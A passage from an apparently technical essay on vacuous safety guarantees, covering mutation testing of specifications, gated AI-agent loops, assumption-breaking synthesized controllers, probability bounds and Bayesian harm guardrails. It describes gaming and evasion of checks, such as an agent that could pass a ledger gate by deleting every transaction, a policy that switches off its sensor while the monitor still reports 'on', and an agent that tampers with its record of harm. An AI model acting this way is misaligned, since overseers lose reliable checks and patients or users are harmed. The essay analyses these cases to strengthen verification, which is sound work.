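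The surviving mutants took more work to interpret. Amaral and colleagues picked 24 files at random and read all 284 surviving mutants in procedures whose specification includes a condition on the result, which took one person eight hours. Of these mutants, 157 were equivalent to the original program, 77 pointed to weak specifications and 50 remained unclear. The 77 came from only five specifications. One was for a program that should return the numbers two lists have in common. It required every returned number to be in both lists but did not require the program to return all such numbers, so a mutant that always returned an empty list passed.

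Goldweber and colleagues mutated specifications rather than programs because specifications are shorter and a tool can automatically discard the uninformative mutants. They expected mutating programs to cause many more false alarms. The reported rates are consistent with this, at 13 of 61 for specifications and at least 157 of 284 for programs, but the two studies used different programs and counted different things. For a safety proof, mutating the policy has the advantage that each mutant is a concrete system, so a person can judge whether it would hurt the patient.

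### An empty ledger balances

The same method works on checks that are much less formal than a proof. Many AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks with software tools, decide for themselves when a task is done. *Bounded Loops* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) describes a system in which a separate program, called a gate, must accept the work before the task counts as done. A loop is a task together with its gate and its limits on time and attempts. The paper's catalogue contains 69 loops, from invoice matching to bug fixing.

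In one loop, the agent had to repair a ledger that did not balance. The gate checked that debits equaled credits and that every transaction had a category. An empty ledger passes both checks, so the agent could succeed by deleting all the transactions. The instructions forbade deleting rows, but the gate didn't check for that. Another gate was supposed to catch invented court citations, but it searched only for citations to law reports on a list of known ones, so it accepted the invented case "Smith v. Jones, 500 F.3d 100".

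To find such gaps, Bhardwaj and colleagues damaged finished work and checked whether the gates detected the damage. A program made most of the changes without access to the gates. Five AI agents, which saw a loop's purpose but not its gate, wrote 38 subtler ones. For example, one of these changes kept the heading of a required clause in a contract but reversed the obligation under it.

They report 47 vacuous gates, sometimes relative to 69 loops and sometimes to 57. The catalogue has 69 loops, and the automatic changes covered 57 of them, although the reasons given for leaving loops out account for only 11, which would leave 58. The 47 are defects, so neither number of loops is a proper denominator. Of these defects, 20 are gates that accepted damaged work, 14 are gates that still did so after a partial repair, 2 are gates that rejected good work, and 11 are gates that reported a failure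 to run when they should have rejected the work. Only the 34 wrong acceptances can be vacuous passes, so "47 vacuous checks in 57 loops" overstates the result.

The measuring program also had gaps. At first it silently skipped several types of gate and covered only 34 loops. Later, it recorded 84 of 233 automatic mutants as "could not run" and left them out of the calculation. The false-accept rate, the share of damaged work that the gates accept, looked perfect because the hard cases were missing.

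Deleting a safeguard is another useful mutation. Every loop in the system declared a time limit, but the software checked the limit only between attempts, so one loop with a limit of 120 seconds ran for more than 300. Bhardwaj and colleagues recommend asking, for every declared limit, which test would fail if someone deleted the code that enforces it, and in this case none would have.

### Mutants wear out

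Bhardwaj and colleagues repaired the gates and repeated the measurement with the same mutants. The repaired gates accepted none of the 171 automatic mutants that should have failed and none of the 38 from the AI agents. Because the repairs targeted exactly these mutants, the result is limited evidence that the gates would reject others.

They then froze the gates and made a new set of mutants. The earlier automatic changes had emptied a file, filled it with blanks or replaced it with filler text. The new ones kept a file's structure but removed its content, leaving, for example, a document with headings and no text under them. The gates accepted 14 of 60, a false-accept rate of 23.3% (95% confidence interval 14.4% to 35.4%). Three of the 14 false accepts were in gates that check contracts and privacy policies for required sections. The team had earlier fixed the same fault in a similar gate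 but had not looked for it in these three.

The 23.3% figure depends on some judgement. The gates originally accepted 21 of 67 mutants, and the researchers removed seven after deciding that the altered work still met its requirement. For example, one gate forbids fixed waiting times in test code, and a mutant that deletes the code also deletes the waiting times. The researchers reviewed only the accepted mutants. If some of the 46 rejected mutants were also harmless, the gates rejected them incorrectly, and the true false-accept rate is higher.

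Bhardwaj and colleagues measured their own system, and the loops, the gates and the automatic mutants all came from the same project. They acknowledge that a fault none of them imagined would be missing from both the gates and the mutants. The rates are therefore weak evidence about other systems. The comparison between old and new mutants is more informative because the gates were the same in both measurements. It shows that a set of mutants no longer measures quality once it has been used to guide repairs.

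The same thing can happen with a bounded proof for the pump. Suppose the threshold-4 mutant passes a four-step proof, so the team extends the proof to five steps. When the team reruns the threshold mutants, every dangerous one now fails, but the slower pump that alternates doses of 2 and 1 still passes.

The old mutants are still worth keeping, because rerunning them will show if somebody has undone a repair. To measure the proof again, an auditor needs mutants that the team has not seen, preferably from somebody who did not write the model. The auditor should record the result before anyone starts on repairs.

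## Checking that the policy cannot meet the specification by breaking an assumption

Many guarantees have the form "if the environment behaves as assumed, no harm follows". A policy can meet such a guarantee by making the assumption false, as the pump does when it ruins the patient's kidneys. *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues, 2014) compares this to a coach who promises the owners to win a match as long as no player is injured. The coach can keep the promise by winning, or by injuring a player in the last few minutes.

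### A pump that switches off its sensor

Suppose the pump reads the level from a sensor, and the safe policy goes on using the last reading if the sensor stops working. A sensor that freezes at 3 is dangerous, because the policy then gives 2 units at every step. The modeller therefore proves safety only for a working sensor:

G on → G (L ≤ 4)

This means that if the sensor is always on, the level never exceeds 4. In the model, the sensor starts on, can fail at any step and does not recover after failing. The pump's software can also switch the sensor off, for example to save power.

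Now take a policy that switches the sensor off at step 1 and always gives 2:

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Sensor | on | off | off | off | off | off |

The patient overdoses at step 5, yet the verifier proves that the policy meets the specification, because the assumption that the sensor is on at every step is false from step 1. Adding the off command to the safe policy has the same effect. That policy then keeps acting on its last reading, 0, and gives 2 units at every step after that.

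This differs from antecedent failure in the model, where no run makes the condition true. Here the model allows many runs in which the sensor stays on, but the policy prevents them. One of those runs gives five doses of 2 and is a harm witness, so the free-action test passes. The verifier also rejects the known-bad pump that always gives 2 and leaves the sensor alone.

The vacuity check flags the policy in the table, since the sensor never stays on under it, but it misses policies that break the assumption only sometimes. Suppose the pump has a button that a nurse can press, and the policy gives safe doses until somebody presses it, then switches the sensor off and gives a dose of 2 forever. On runs without a button press, the sensor stays on and the level stays safe, so the auditor gets an interesting witness. Both halves of the specification also affect the result, so the check does not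 flag the policy.

### How automatic synthesis runs into the problem

An engineer is unlikely to write such a policy on purpose. But in reactive synthesis, a program constructs the policy from a specification and may return any policy that meets the specification. The usual input is an assumption-guarantee specification, "assumptions → guarantees", where the assumptions describe the environment and the guarantees describe what the policy must achieve.

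Both the assumptions and the guarantees can contain safety and liveness properties. A safety property, such as "the level never exceeds 4", rules something out, and any violation shows after finitely many steps. A liveness property requires something to happen eventually or infinitely often, and any finite beginning of a run can be extended to satisfy it. For example, GF on means that the sensor is on infinitely often.

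GR(1), short for General Reactivity of rank 1, is a class of these specifications for which synthesis is comparatively fast. Bloem, Jobstmann and colleagues (2011), in *Synthesis of Reactive(1) Designs*, give the core of it as

(GF p₁ ∧ … ∧ GF pₘ) → (GF q₁ ∧ … ∧ GF qₙ)

where each p and q is a plain statement about a single state. So if the environment makes every p true infinitely often, the policy must make every q true infinitely often. The full form adds starting conditions and safety rules for both sides. For arbitrary formulas of linear temporal logic, synthesis can take time that grows doubly exponentially with the length of the formula. For GR(1), the number of steps grows in proportion to m·n·N², where N is the number of states.

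The problem is built into this algorithm. The policy it constructs meets the specification either by cycling through the goals q₁ to qₙ forever or by preventing one of the p's from ever becoming true again after some point.

*Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis* (Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck, 2019) gives an example in a small maze with two rows of three cells, connected only through the middle column. One robot has to keep visiting the upper left and lower right cells. The specification assumes that a second robot keeps visiting the lower left and upper right cells, so it always clears the middle column eventually. A sensible policy waits for the second robot to cross, then crosses. The synthesis tool slugs instead returned a policy that waits until the second robot is in the upper row, then moves into the lower left cell and stays there forever. The second robot can no longer reach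 that cell, so the assumption fails and the policy meets the specification without the first robot ever visiting its own goals again.

A policy can make it impossible for the environment to satisfy two assumptions that are otherwise compatible. Ehlers, Könighofer and Bloem (2015), in *Synthesizing Cooperative Reactive Mission Plans*, describe a robot whose specification assumes that a door is open infinitely often, and also that the door never opens while the robot stands just inside it. If the robot stands at the closed door forever, the environment cannot satisfy both assumptions, so the specification no longer requires the robot to do its tasks. Allowing the door to stay closed in that situation would fix this case, but Ehlers and colleagues point out that such cases can be numerous and hard to find.

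Maoz and Ringert (2016) call a specification "non-well-separated" if a policy can meet it by breaking an assumption. *On Well-Separation of GR(1) Specifications* analysed 79 specifications and found the problem to be common. This is better evidence of how often the problem occurs than the maze, which Majumdar and colleagues built to show the effect.

### No harm before an assumption fails

A simple remedy is to require that the policy cause no harm unless an assumption has already failed. This is the standard reading in GR(1) synthesis, where it is called strict implication. For the pump, the requirement becomes G (H on → L ≤ 4), where H means "at every step so far".

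The stricter formula rejects some bad policies that the plain implication accepts. A pump that always gives 2 and switches the sensor off at step 6 satisfies the plain implication, because the sensor does not stay on forever. It fails the stricter formula because the level reaches 5 while the sensor is still on. The stricter formula is also no harder to solve, since the GR(1) algorithm handles it directly but needs two extra variables for the plain implication.

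But the policy that switches the sensor off at step 1 still passes, because the assumption has already failed by step 5. Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues give a similar example without any safety violation. The assumptions are that requests keep coming and that nobody repeats a request before the system has granted it. The guarantee is that the system eventually grants every request. If the system never grants anything, the environment can send only one request and then has to wait forever. The system never breaks a safety rule, so strict implication accepts it.

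### Leaving the environment a way to keep its assumptions

A stronger remedy requires the policy to leave the environment able to fulfil its assumptions. *Obliging games* (Chatterjee, Horn and Löding, 2010) gives an early formal version. The policy must ensure a strong condition whatever the environment does, while always allowing the environment to satisfy a weak condition. This means that every finite beginning of a run under the policy must have some continuation under the policy that satisfies the weak condition.

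For the pump, the strong condition is the implication and the weak condition is that the sensor stays on. After the off command at step 1, no continuation has a working sensor, so the policy fails. Taken literally, however, the definition also rejects the safe policy in this model, because a sensor that has failed by itself leaves no such continuation either. With an "always" assumption like this one, the auditor can apply the test only while the assumption still holds:

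AG (on → EX on)

EX means "in some next state", so the formula requires that whenever the sensor is on, it can still be on one step later. The safe policy passes. The policy in the table fails at the first step, and the policy with the button fails as soon as somebody presses it.

How hard an obliging game is to solve depends on its conditions. Chatterjee and colleagues reduce obliging games to ordinary games in linear time when both conditions are Muller conditions, which specify the sets of states that a run may visit infinitely often. For Streett conditions, which require a grant for every kind of request that recurs forever, they prove the problem co-NP-complete, so probably no algorithm is fast on all cases. *Supervisory Controller Synthesis for Non-terminating Processes is an Obliging Game* (2020) gives a general reduction that multiplies the number of states by the size of the automaton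 that describes the weak condition.

Majumdar and colleagues adapted the idea to GR(1) with liveness assumptions. They call a policy non-conflicting if, at every point in every run, the environment can still go on to fulfil those assumptions. For a single assumption GF p, this amounts to AG EF p, meaning that a state where p holds always remains reachable. One run is not enough to decide this, because if the second robot never returns to the lower left cell, it may be unable to, or it may just have gone elsewhere.

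Their algorithm has the same worst-case growth as ordinary GR(1) synthesis but was slower in practice. In a maze with 20 rows, the ordinary algorithm took 21 seconds and returned a policy with 64 states, while theirs took 201 seconds and returned one with 5,799. The small policy was useless because it blocked the other robot, as did every policy the ordinary algorithm returned for the original mazes. After they changed the rules to make blocking impossible, the ordinary algorithm took 37 seconds and returned 3,926 states, while theirs took 163 seconds and returned 6,000. Gorenstein, Maoz and Ringert (2024), in *Kind Controllers and Fast Heuristics for Non-Well-Separated GR(1) Specifications*, also synthesize controllers that never prevent the environment from satisfying an assumption, and they add quick tests for specifications in which this problem can arise.

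By this definition, a non-conflicting policy that meets a "never" requirement under liveness assumptions also meets it without them. Suppose such a policy meets "GF on → G (L ≤ 4)" in a version of the model where a nurse can replace the sensor. If some run reached an overdose, the environment could continue it so that the sensor is on infinitely often. That run would satisfy the assumption and violate the guarantee, which contradicts the proof, so no run reaches an overdose. An auditor can therefore delete the liveness assumptions and rerun the proof of each "never" clause. If a proof now fails, the system can reach a state from which the environment can no longer fulfil those assumptions.

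### Moving the condition into the guarantee

The auditor can also make the policy responsible for whatever it controls. Requiring G on as a guarantee rejects the bad policy, but it also rejects the safe one, since no software can stop the hardware from failing. The auditor therefore has to split the condition, making "the pump never sends the off command" a guarantee and keeping "the sensor stays on" as an assumption. The policy can then no longer break the assumption by sending that command.

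This needs only an extra clause and someone who knows every command that affects the sensor, not a new algorithm. In a related step, Majumdar and colleagues' algorithm leaves the environment free only if every run that meets the guarantees also meets the assumptions. Otherwise, they add the missing assumptions to the policy's goals.

The table compares the remedies on four policies. The last policy follows the safe dosing rule but queries the sensor so often that it drains the battery in one step, so the sensor stays on only if a nurse changes the battery at every step. Each requirement below the first applies in addition to the plain implication.

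| Requirement | Safe policy | Always 2, off at step 1 | Always 2, off at step 6 | Safe doses, drained battery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain implication | passes | passes | passes | passes |
| No overdose before the sensor fails | passes | passes | fails | passes |
| The sensor can always stay on | passes | fails | fails | passes |
| No off command | passes | fails | fails | passes |

A policy that drains the sensor's battery passes the check because the sensor can stay on in principle. In a real ward, the nurse will miss a battery change, the policy will act on an old reading, and the patient may overdose. Majumdar and colleagues concede that their condition assumes a "maximally flexible" environment. If the second robot in the maze must recharge in one corner before moving on, a non-conflicting policy may still block that corner.

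None of these requirements constrains the doses after the sensor fails on its own. Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues give the example of an air traffic system that must work for fewer than 100 simultaneous arrivals. When more planes arrive, a system that meets only the implication may stop serving planes altogether. For the pump, the best repair is a policy that gives a dose of 0 whenever the sensor is off. The level can then only fall, so G (L ≤ 4) holds without any assumption about the sensor, though the patient gets no drug until somebody replaces the sensor.

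A proof that needs the assumption may still tolerate brief failures of it. In the work that Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues survey, a k-resilient system keeps its guarantees despite up to k violations of its safety assumptions between sufficiently long trouble-free periods. Suppose the pump's sensor can miss a reading and recover. If it misses the reading that follows a 3, the safe policy gives 2 units at level 4 and causes an overdose. The threshold-2 policy, which settles at level 3, avoids an overdose after one missed reading because the level reaches only 4.

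### The audit procedure

An auditor can check any conditional guarantee in five steps:

1. List the assumptions, including those in the world model that nobody wrote as an "if", such as the body clearing 1 unit per step. A proof core helps to find the ones the proof uses.
2. Mark every assumption that the policy's actions could influence. This needs someone who knows the real device and the patient, because the model may leave the influence out.
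3. In the free-action model, stop the environment from breaking the assumption by itself and search for a run on which it fails anyway. With hardware failures disabled, EF ¬on finds the off command at step 1.
4. Put the policy under audit back in, restore the environment's own failures, and check AG (on → EX on), or AG EF p for an assumption of the form GF p.
5. For every assumption the policy can break, forbid the action in the guarantee or prove safety without the assumption, and rerun the proof.

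The search in step 3 shows only that some policy could break the assumption, so it can succeed even if the policy being audited does not. *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis* (2008) sets a corresponding requirement for the assumptions themselves, that some environment can satisfy them whatever the system does. The sensor assumption fails this requirement as long as the off command exists. Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues call a similar condition "rather strong", but an auditor can test it before there is any policy. Tools can help with the search in large specifications. *Low-Effort Specification Debugging and Analysis* (2014) gives a way to compute the positions from which the system can falsify the safety assumptions, and Maoz and Ringert's tool finds a minimal set of assumptions that causes the problem.

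Step 2 matters most when the model omits an effect that could break an assumption. The pump's model leaves out the kidney damage that a few steps at level 4 might cause, so the search in step 3 finds nothing. If a doctor confirms the risk, the modeller should add the damage as a possible transition. The check in step 4 would still not catch the danger, because the kidneys may also stay healthy. But a proof of G (L ≤ 4) in the new model that assumes nothing about clearance fails for the policy that holds the level at 4 and succeeds for the one that settles at 3.

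### Monitoring assumptions while the system runs

A proof of an implication guarantees nothing about the patient once the assumption is false, but a monitor can at least report the violation. For the pump, the monitor checks at each step that the sensor is on, and can also compare each new reading with L + d − 1 to see whether the body is still clearing the drug. These checks catch violations caused by the environment and violations that nobody thought the policy could cause.

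A monitor is useful only if there is time to respond and something safe to do. With the policy in the table, the alarm comes at step 1 and the overdose at step 5. If the sensor freezes at a reading of 3, the safe policy causes an overdose two steps after that reading, which is too soon to fetch a nurse. An automatic backup that gives a dose of 0 works in both cases. It also works if the kidneys fail at level 4, provided the monitor detects the failure before the next dose. The proof for the backup must not use the assumption whose failure triggers the backup.

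If the backup is a human operator, the controller has to warn them early. Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues describe a method by Li and co-workers in which the controller compares the environment's behaviour with a strategy that would defeat the specification. The controller calls the operator at least a set number of steps before a state where failure is possible, and only while the environment is following that strategy.

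No monitor can detect a violation of a liveness assumption. If the second robot has not yet returned to its corner, it may still return, however long the monitor has waited. The modeller can replace "eventually" with a deadline the monitor can check, such as "within 50 steps", but this is a stronger assumption and needs a new proof.

Monitoring does not make a policy safe if the specification permits unsafe behaviour once an alarm has sounded. "No overdose unless the alarm has sounded" is strict implication again, and the pump that switches off its sensor meets it even if it gives an overdose after the alarm. Monitoring also adds the assumption that the monitor reports correctly. If the software that chooses the doses can also write to the sensor's status line, a policy could switch the sensor off and leave the status at "on". The free-action model should therefore include the monitor, so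 that the auditor can search for a run on which the sensor is off and the monitor reports nothing.

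## Checking that probability bounds and worst-case models rule something out

Some assumptions will occasionally fail whatever the policy does, and a model can assign probabilities to these failures. Suppose the pump patient's clearance fails at each step with probability q. The verifier can then no longer prove that an overdose never happens, but it can prove that the probability of an overdose is at most p. This bound is vacuous if the model gives the dangerous event probability zero, or if p is so high that the bound rules nothing out.

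A patient starts at level 4 under the safe policy. The pump gives 1 unit per step, so the level stays at 4 until the first clearance failure raises it to 5. If failures are independent, clearance works n times in a row with probability (1 − q)ⁿ, so the chance of an overdose within n steps is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. The table gives the chance of an overdose within 1,000 steps for this policy, the pump that always gives 2, and the timid policy, which stays safe even if the body clears nothing. Where q has a range, the table shows the worst case.

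| Assumption about q | Safe policy | Timid policy | Always 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| q = 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| q = 0.001 | 63% | 0 | 1 |
| q at most 0.0001 | 9.5% | 0 | 1 |
| q anywhere from 0 to 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The safe policy's bound goes from perfect to vacuous, although neither the pump nor the patient has changed. In the last row, the proof no longer distinguishes the safe policy from the pump that always gives 2. The timid policy's 0 is a real result because it holds for every q.

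Without a time limit, the safe policy's bound is 0 if q is exactly 0 and 1 otherwise, because any nonzero q makes a failure certain eventually.

### The same records, two bounds

Suppose the hospital has observed 1,000 steps without a clearance failure. Setting q to the observed frequency gives q = 0, so the bound for the next 1,000 steps is also 0. A more careful choice is the largest q that would still produce 1,000 steps without a failure 5% of the time. That q is about 0.003, which gives a bound of 95%. Lowering the bound to 1% at the same confidence level would take about 300,000 steps without a failure.

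Simulation can hide a rare event in the same way. If an overdose happens in 1 of every 10,000 simulated runs, a batch of 1,000 runs has about a 90% chance of containing none and giving an estimate of 0. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025), by Ammann, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, accepts estimates that converge to a correct bound with more computation as one type of guarantee. Ammann concedes that nobody can fully trust such an estimate at any given point, because the sampling may have missed something. An auditor who receives a bound of 0 should ask whether it was proved or estimated by counting simulated runs.

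### Comparing a bound with the best and worst policies

The free-action test can be adapted to probability bounds by computing the highest probability of harm under any policy. Probabilistic model checkers can do this for a Markov decision process, in which the policy picks an action and the next state is random. If this maximum is no higher than the proved bound, the bound holds for every policy and gives no information about the one under audit.

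Finding a harm witness does not show that a probability bound rules anything out. Suppose a mechanical lock blocks any dose above 1 at level 4 or higher, and q is 0.001. A witness exists, since a dose of 1 at level 4 causes an overdose on a step where clearance fails. But no policy can make an overdose more likely than q at any step, so the probability of an overdose over 1,000 steps is at most about 63%. The safe policy reaches this maximum. A proved bound of 64% would therefore hold for any software.

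The lowest probability that any policy can reach is also worth computing. For the pump it is 0, which the timid policy achieves, so the safe policy's 63% results from the policy itself. If the lowest value were 60%, either no policy could make the situation safe or the model would be too pessimistic to support a useful guarantee.

### Errors in the model add up

Dalrymple and colleagues give a (1 − ε)ⁿ rule for a world model that is wrong with probability at most ε per step. The rule has the same form as the pump's formula. With ε = 0.001, even a flawless proof only bounds the probability of harm at 9.5% over 100 steps, 63% over 1,000 and 99.995% over 10,000. To guarantee a 99% chance of safety over 10,000 steps, the modeller would need an ε of about one in a million.

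If the proof allows harm with probability p, the total risk is at most p + 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ. For p = 1% and 100 steps, this bound is 10.5%. Lowering p to 0.1% reduces the bound only to 9.6%, so the effort would be better spent on improving the model.

The rule also requires that the chance of an error at each step be at most ε, given that no error has happened yet. If the modeller knows only that each step's average error rate is at most ε, the guarantee drops in the worst case to 1 − nε, which is already 0 after 1,000 steps. Many errors are harmless, though, so the real system may be much safer than either formula suggests.

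The value of ε also depends on the policy. The capped pump model's error rate would be 0 on the safe policy's records, but under the pump that always gives 2, the same model is wrong at the first dose after level 4. An auditor should therefore reject an error rate measured under a different policy.

One response is to shorten the horizon. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest deploying a system for a limited time, then shutting it down or switching it to a safe mode unless it passes verification again. This helps only if the new verification catches errors, since ten blocks of 100 steps carry the same total risk as 1,000 steps in a row.

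Ammann describes a design that makes short-horizon checks more useful. An advanced controller runs the system, and the verifier checks only that, over the next few steps, the system stays in states from which a simple backup controller can still keep it safe. If the pump's backup gives a dose of 0, the level can't rise once the backup takes over, so the verifier can allow any dose d with L + d ≤ 4. This works however often clearance fails, and the timid policy gives the largest allowed dose at each level. It still relies on the assumption that a dose never raises the level by more than its own size.

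### Guarantees over a set of models

A modeller who doesn't know which model is right can prove a bound that holds for every model in a set. The bound is then the worst case over the set, so removing models can lower it but never raise it. If the bound is too high for the hospital, the modeller will be tempted to remove the models responsible.

In the extreme case the set of models is empty, so any claim about all of its members is true. Suppose one data sheet puts the failure rate q at 0.002 or more, another puts it at 0.001 or less, and the modeller adds both as constraints. No value of q meets both. A program that starts its running maximum at 0 and then loops over the models has none to check, so it reports a worst case of 0, the best possible bound. The same happens if the modeller keeps only the models that fit the hospital's data and none of them fit.

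A large set of models is no better if none of them allows harm. For example, 500 models could differ in the patient's weight, the size of the reservoir and the speed of the motor, but all cap the level at 4. The worst case over all 500 is then 0 for every policy. For each hazard, the auditor should ask how many models in the set contain a witness, and what evidence supports the limits that all the models share.

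At the other extreme, Dalrymple and colleagues list specifications that must hold in all possible worlds as the most ambitious option. In some possible world the level jumps to 6 whatever the pump does, so no bound below 1 on the probability of an overdose can hold. A claim about the pump's own outputs can still hold, such as "the pump never commands a dose of 2 after a reading of 4".

### Vacuity in probabilistic model checking

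Probabilistic requirements can also pass vacuously. Suppose the requirement is that, with probability at least 99%, every sensor fault is followed by a dose of 0. If faults occur in only 0.5% of the model's runs, a pump that doubles the dose after a fault also meets the requirement. An auditor can detect this by replacing "the next dose is 0" with "false". The changed requirement still passes because it holds on the 99.5% of runs without a fault. The auditor can fix the requirement by asking for a dose of 0 with probability at least 99% given that a fault has occurred. If faults have probability zero, that conditional probability is undefined, which at least makes the vacuity visible.

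The same replacement catches a completely trivial bound but not a missing hazard. "The probability of an overdose is at most 1" still holds after the tool replaces "overdose" with "true", so the tool reports it. A bound of 0.99 fails after the replacement, so the tool doesn't report it. The same is true of a bound of 0 from the capped model.

*Quantified Linear Temporal Logic over Probabilistic Systems* (Piribauer, Baier and colleagues, 2021) extends trace vacuity to probabilistic models. Trace vacuity replaces part of a requirement with an unconstrained variable. For Markov decision processes, the check is in the same complexity class as ordinary model checking. For Markov chains, where the policy is fixed and only chance is left, it can be exponentially harder than ordinary model checking. In both cases the time grows polynomially with the size of the model, and since requirements tend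 to be short, the check may still be practical.

They also studied inherent vacuity, where part of the formula has no effect in any model. Testing for it requires only the formula, not a model or probabilities, and takes a polynomial amount of memory. They consider the test reasonable to add to everyday verification, and an auditor could run it first.

Another check looks for a suspiciously small system that meets the specification. Bertrand, Fearnley and Schewe proposed this in *Bounded Satisfiability for PCTL* (2012) for probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL), which uses probability thresholds where CTL uses "every run" or "some run". Their example is a specification that permits a network to go down and recover. A mistake in it might allow the network to go down again immediately after each recovery, and such a system needs far fewer states than a working network. For the pump, a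 search on "the probability of an overdose is at most 1%" would return a single state in which the level is 0 forever, which corresponds to the pump that never gives any drug.

The search considers only models with a limited number of states whose random choices a fair coin can simulate. Bertrand and colleagues found that their program handled long formulas well but many states badly. That suits a search for small loopholes, although they tested it only on an academic case study. *The Satisfiability and Validity Problems for Probabilistic Computational Tree Logic* (2025) proved that no program can decide for every PCTL formula whether any model satisfies it, so a complete test is impossible. This question was still open in 2012.

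### A bound that learns from data

The methods so far require someone to choose the set of models. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio et al.) instead uses data to weight the models. Each theory about the world starts with a prior probability. Each observation then changes the theory's weight in proportion to how likely the theory made that observation, which gives its posterior probability. The aim is to bound the probability of harm under the true theory without knowing which theory is true.

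One version of the bound assumes that the observations are independent draws from a fixed distribution. After enough data, the true theory's harm probability is at most that of a "cautious but plausible" theory, defined as the theory with the highest product of posterior probability and harm probability. The theorem guarantees that some amount of data is enough but doesn't give the amount, so an auditor can't tell whether the bound already applies. An agent that changes its behaviour as it learns also breaks the independence assumption.

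The version without that assumption rests on a fact about posteriors. The inverse of the true theory's posterior never rises on average. So, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's posterior never falls below δ times its prior. This leads to two bounds, and each holds with probability at least 1 − δ at all times:

- The weaker bound takes the highest product of posterior and harm probability among all theories and divides it by δ times the true theory's prior.
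- The stronger bound ranks the theories by posterior and keeps each one that has at least a share α of the combined posterior of itself and all theories above it. If α is smaller than δ times the true theory's prior, the true theory stays in the set, so the highest harm probability in the set is a valid bound.

Suppose three theories about the pump have equal priors, and they set q to 0, 0.001 and 0.1. The hospital has again observed 1,000 steps without a failure.

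| Theory | Posterior | Chance of overdose in the next 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| q = 0 | 0.73 | 0 |
| q = 0.001 | 0.27 | 0.63 |
| q = 0.1 | almost 0 | almost 1 |

With δ = 0.05, the weaker bound is 0.27 × 0.63 divided by 0.05/3, or about 10, which is trivial because a probability can't exceed 1. The stronger bound drops the third theory and gives 63%. With 1,000 theories instead of three, α would have to be below 0.00005. A theory with a posterior of only 0.0001 that predicted an overdose with certainty would then stay in the set and raise the stronger bound to 1.

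Both bounds assume that the true theory is among the candidates and has a prior above zero. If the true q were 0.002, the chance of an overdose would be 86%, above the bound of 63%. A run of 1,000 clean steps would not look odd, because it happens 14% of the time at that rate. More data would not correct the bound, since 0.001 is the closest of the three candidates and its posterior would approach 1. If every candidate capped the level at 4, the bound would always be 0, and the theorem would still be true by antecedent failure.

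Bengio and colleagues simulated a slot machine with ten arms. Each arm's average reward depends on a hidden list of ten zeros and ones, which gives 1,024 theories with equal priors. The machine "explodes" if a reward exceeds a threshold. A guardrail blocks every action whose estimated probability of harm is above a limit. They ran 10,000 episodes of up to 25 steps for each setting.

With α near 0, the guardrail from the stronger bound blocked almost everything, so there were few explosions and little reward. With α near 1, it rarely blocked anything, and explosions were frequent. In between, it performed about as well as a guardrail that averages the theories' predictions. Even with a guardrail that used the true theory, the machine exploded often when the risk limit was 10% per step, because 25 steps at that risk give a 93% chance of an explosion.

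For this set-up, the theorem guarantees that the estimate is high enough in at least a fraction 1 − 1,024α of cases. This is negative for any α above about 0.001, so the guarantee is trivial there. In the experiment, the estimates were high enough far more often than the theorem guarantees. But for actions with a true harm probability of 0.5, a large α usually gave estimates that were too low, so the good overall rate came from the less dangerous actions. The true theory was always among the candidates, so the experiment provides no evidence about what happens when it is missing.

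Bengio and colleagues also consider an agent that interferes with the record of harm. As long as the recording works, the theory "harm has occurred" and the theory "the record shows harm" make the same predictions, so no data can separate them. With a small enough α, both are likely to stay in the set. If the theory about real harm counts tampering as harmful, the guardrail can block the first attempt. Bengio and colleagues list further open problems, including how to correct for errors when a neural network estimates the posteriors and how to keep the agent from finding loopholes in the estimate.

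### Can a cautious model of an open-ended world rule anything out?

Such guarantees can work for general-purpose AI only if someone can build an over-approximation that is sound, meaning that it includes every real behaviour, and that still excludes something. It is easy to meet just one of these requirements. For example, the bound "the level is between 0 and 6" is sound but useless, while the capped model excludes overdoses but is wrong.

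Ammann argues that people underrate what is possible because they confuse accuracy with exactness. A model need not predict an exact temperature, since an upper bound of 50 degrees may be enough for a proof. But that bound helps only if the harm starts above 50 degrees, and a bound of 5,000 degrees would be just as sound even if it ruled out no harm.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, commenting on Ammann's post, called the claim that non-vacuous sound over-approximations are feasible "risible" and the whole programme "vaporware". He also objected that its advocates argue for its feasibility by citing well-understood, closed domains, but argue for its importance by citing the urgent need for guarantees on near-future AI. He had attended the workshop where Dalrymple and colleagues drafted their proposal, and he did not object in principle to formal tools as a complement to current practice.

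People are the hardest part to model. If a nurse may inject any amount at any time, the worst-case probability is 1 for every policy, even for the pump that gives nothing. If the nurse adds at most 1 unit per step and the body always clears its unit, the timid policy is safe again, because an extra unit has the same effect as a failed clearance. So the proof must assume a limit on what nurses do, and real nurses must stay within it.

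Another commenter asked how to build a sound over-approximation of human psychology. Someone replied that one could assume no message shorter than N bits can manipulate a person. Ammann had proposed that an AI give only answers that are provably correct and unique, so its only choice is whether to answer, which conveys at most one bit. People could then use the system N times. The assumption rules something out, so it is not vacuous, but the person who suggested it admitted that nobody knows a good value for N and that the timing of the answers could leak more information.

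Ammann's most detailed example concerns screening DNA sequences. Predicting the course of an infection is hopeless, but one could check whether any protein of a virus can help it enter a human cell, and block every sequence that might allow this. Ammann notes that this would also block some useful gene therapies, that binding to human cells is too broad a criterion by itself, and that the full plan is beyond current capabilities. The example still shows how a coarse model can avoid the need for an exact one. Testing would be needed to find out whether the screen clears enough harmless sequences to be useful.

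Dalrymple and colleagues anticipate the objection that the world is too complex to model. They reply that a model can include its own uncertainty, which makes the guarantee weaker where the model is weaker. That is true, but the probability bound may weaken all the way to 1, which rules nothing out. They also argue that an AI able to carry out complicated dangerous plans reliably would show that sufficiently accurate world models are possible. But a model accurate enough for one plan may not be accurate enough for a safety proof, which has to cover all of them. Finally, they argue that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, which a world model makes explicit. This is a good reason to write the assumptions down, but it does not make a strong guarantee easier to get.

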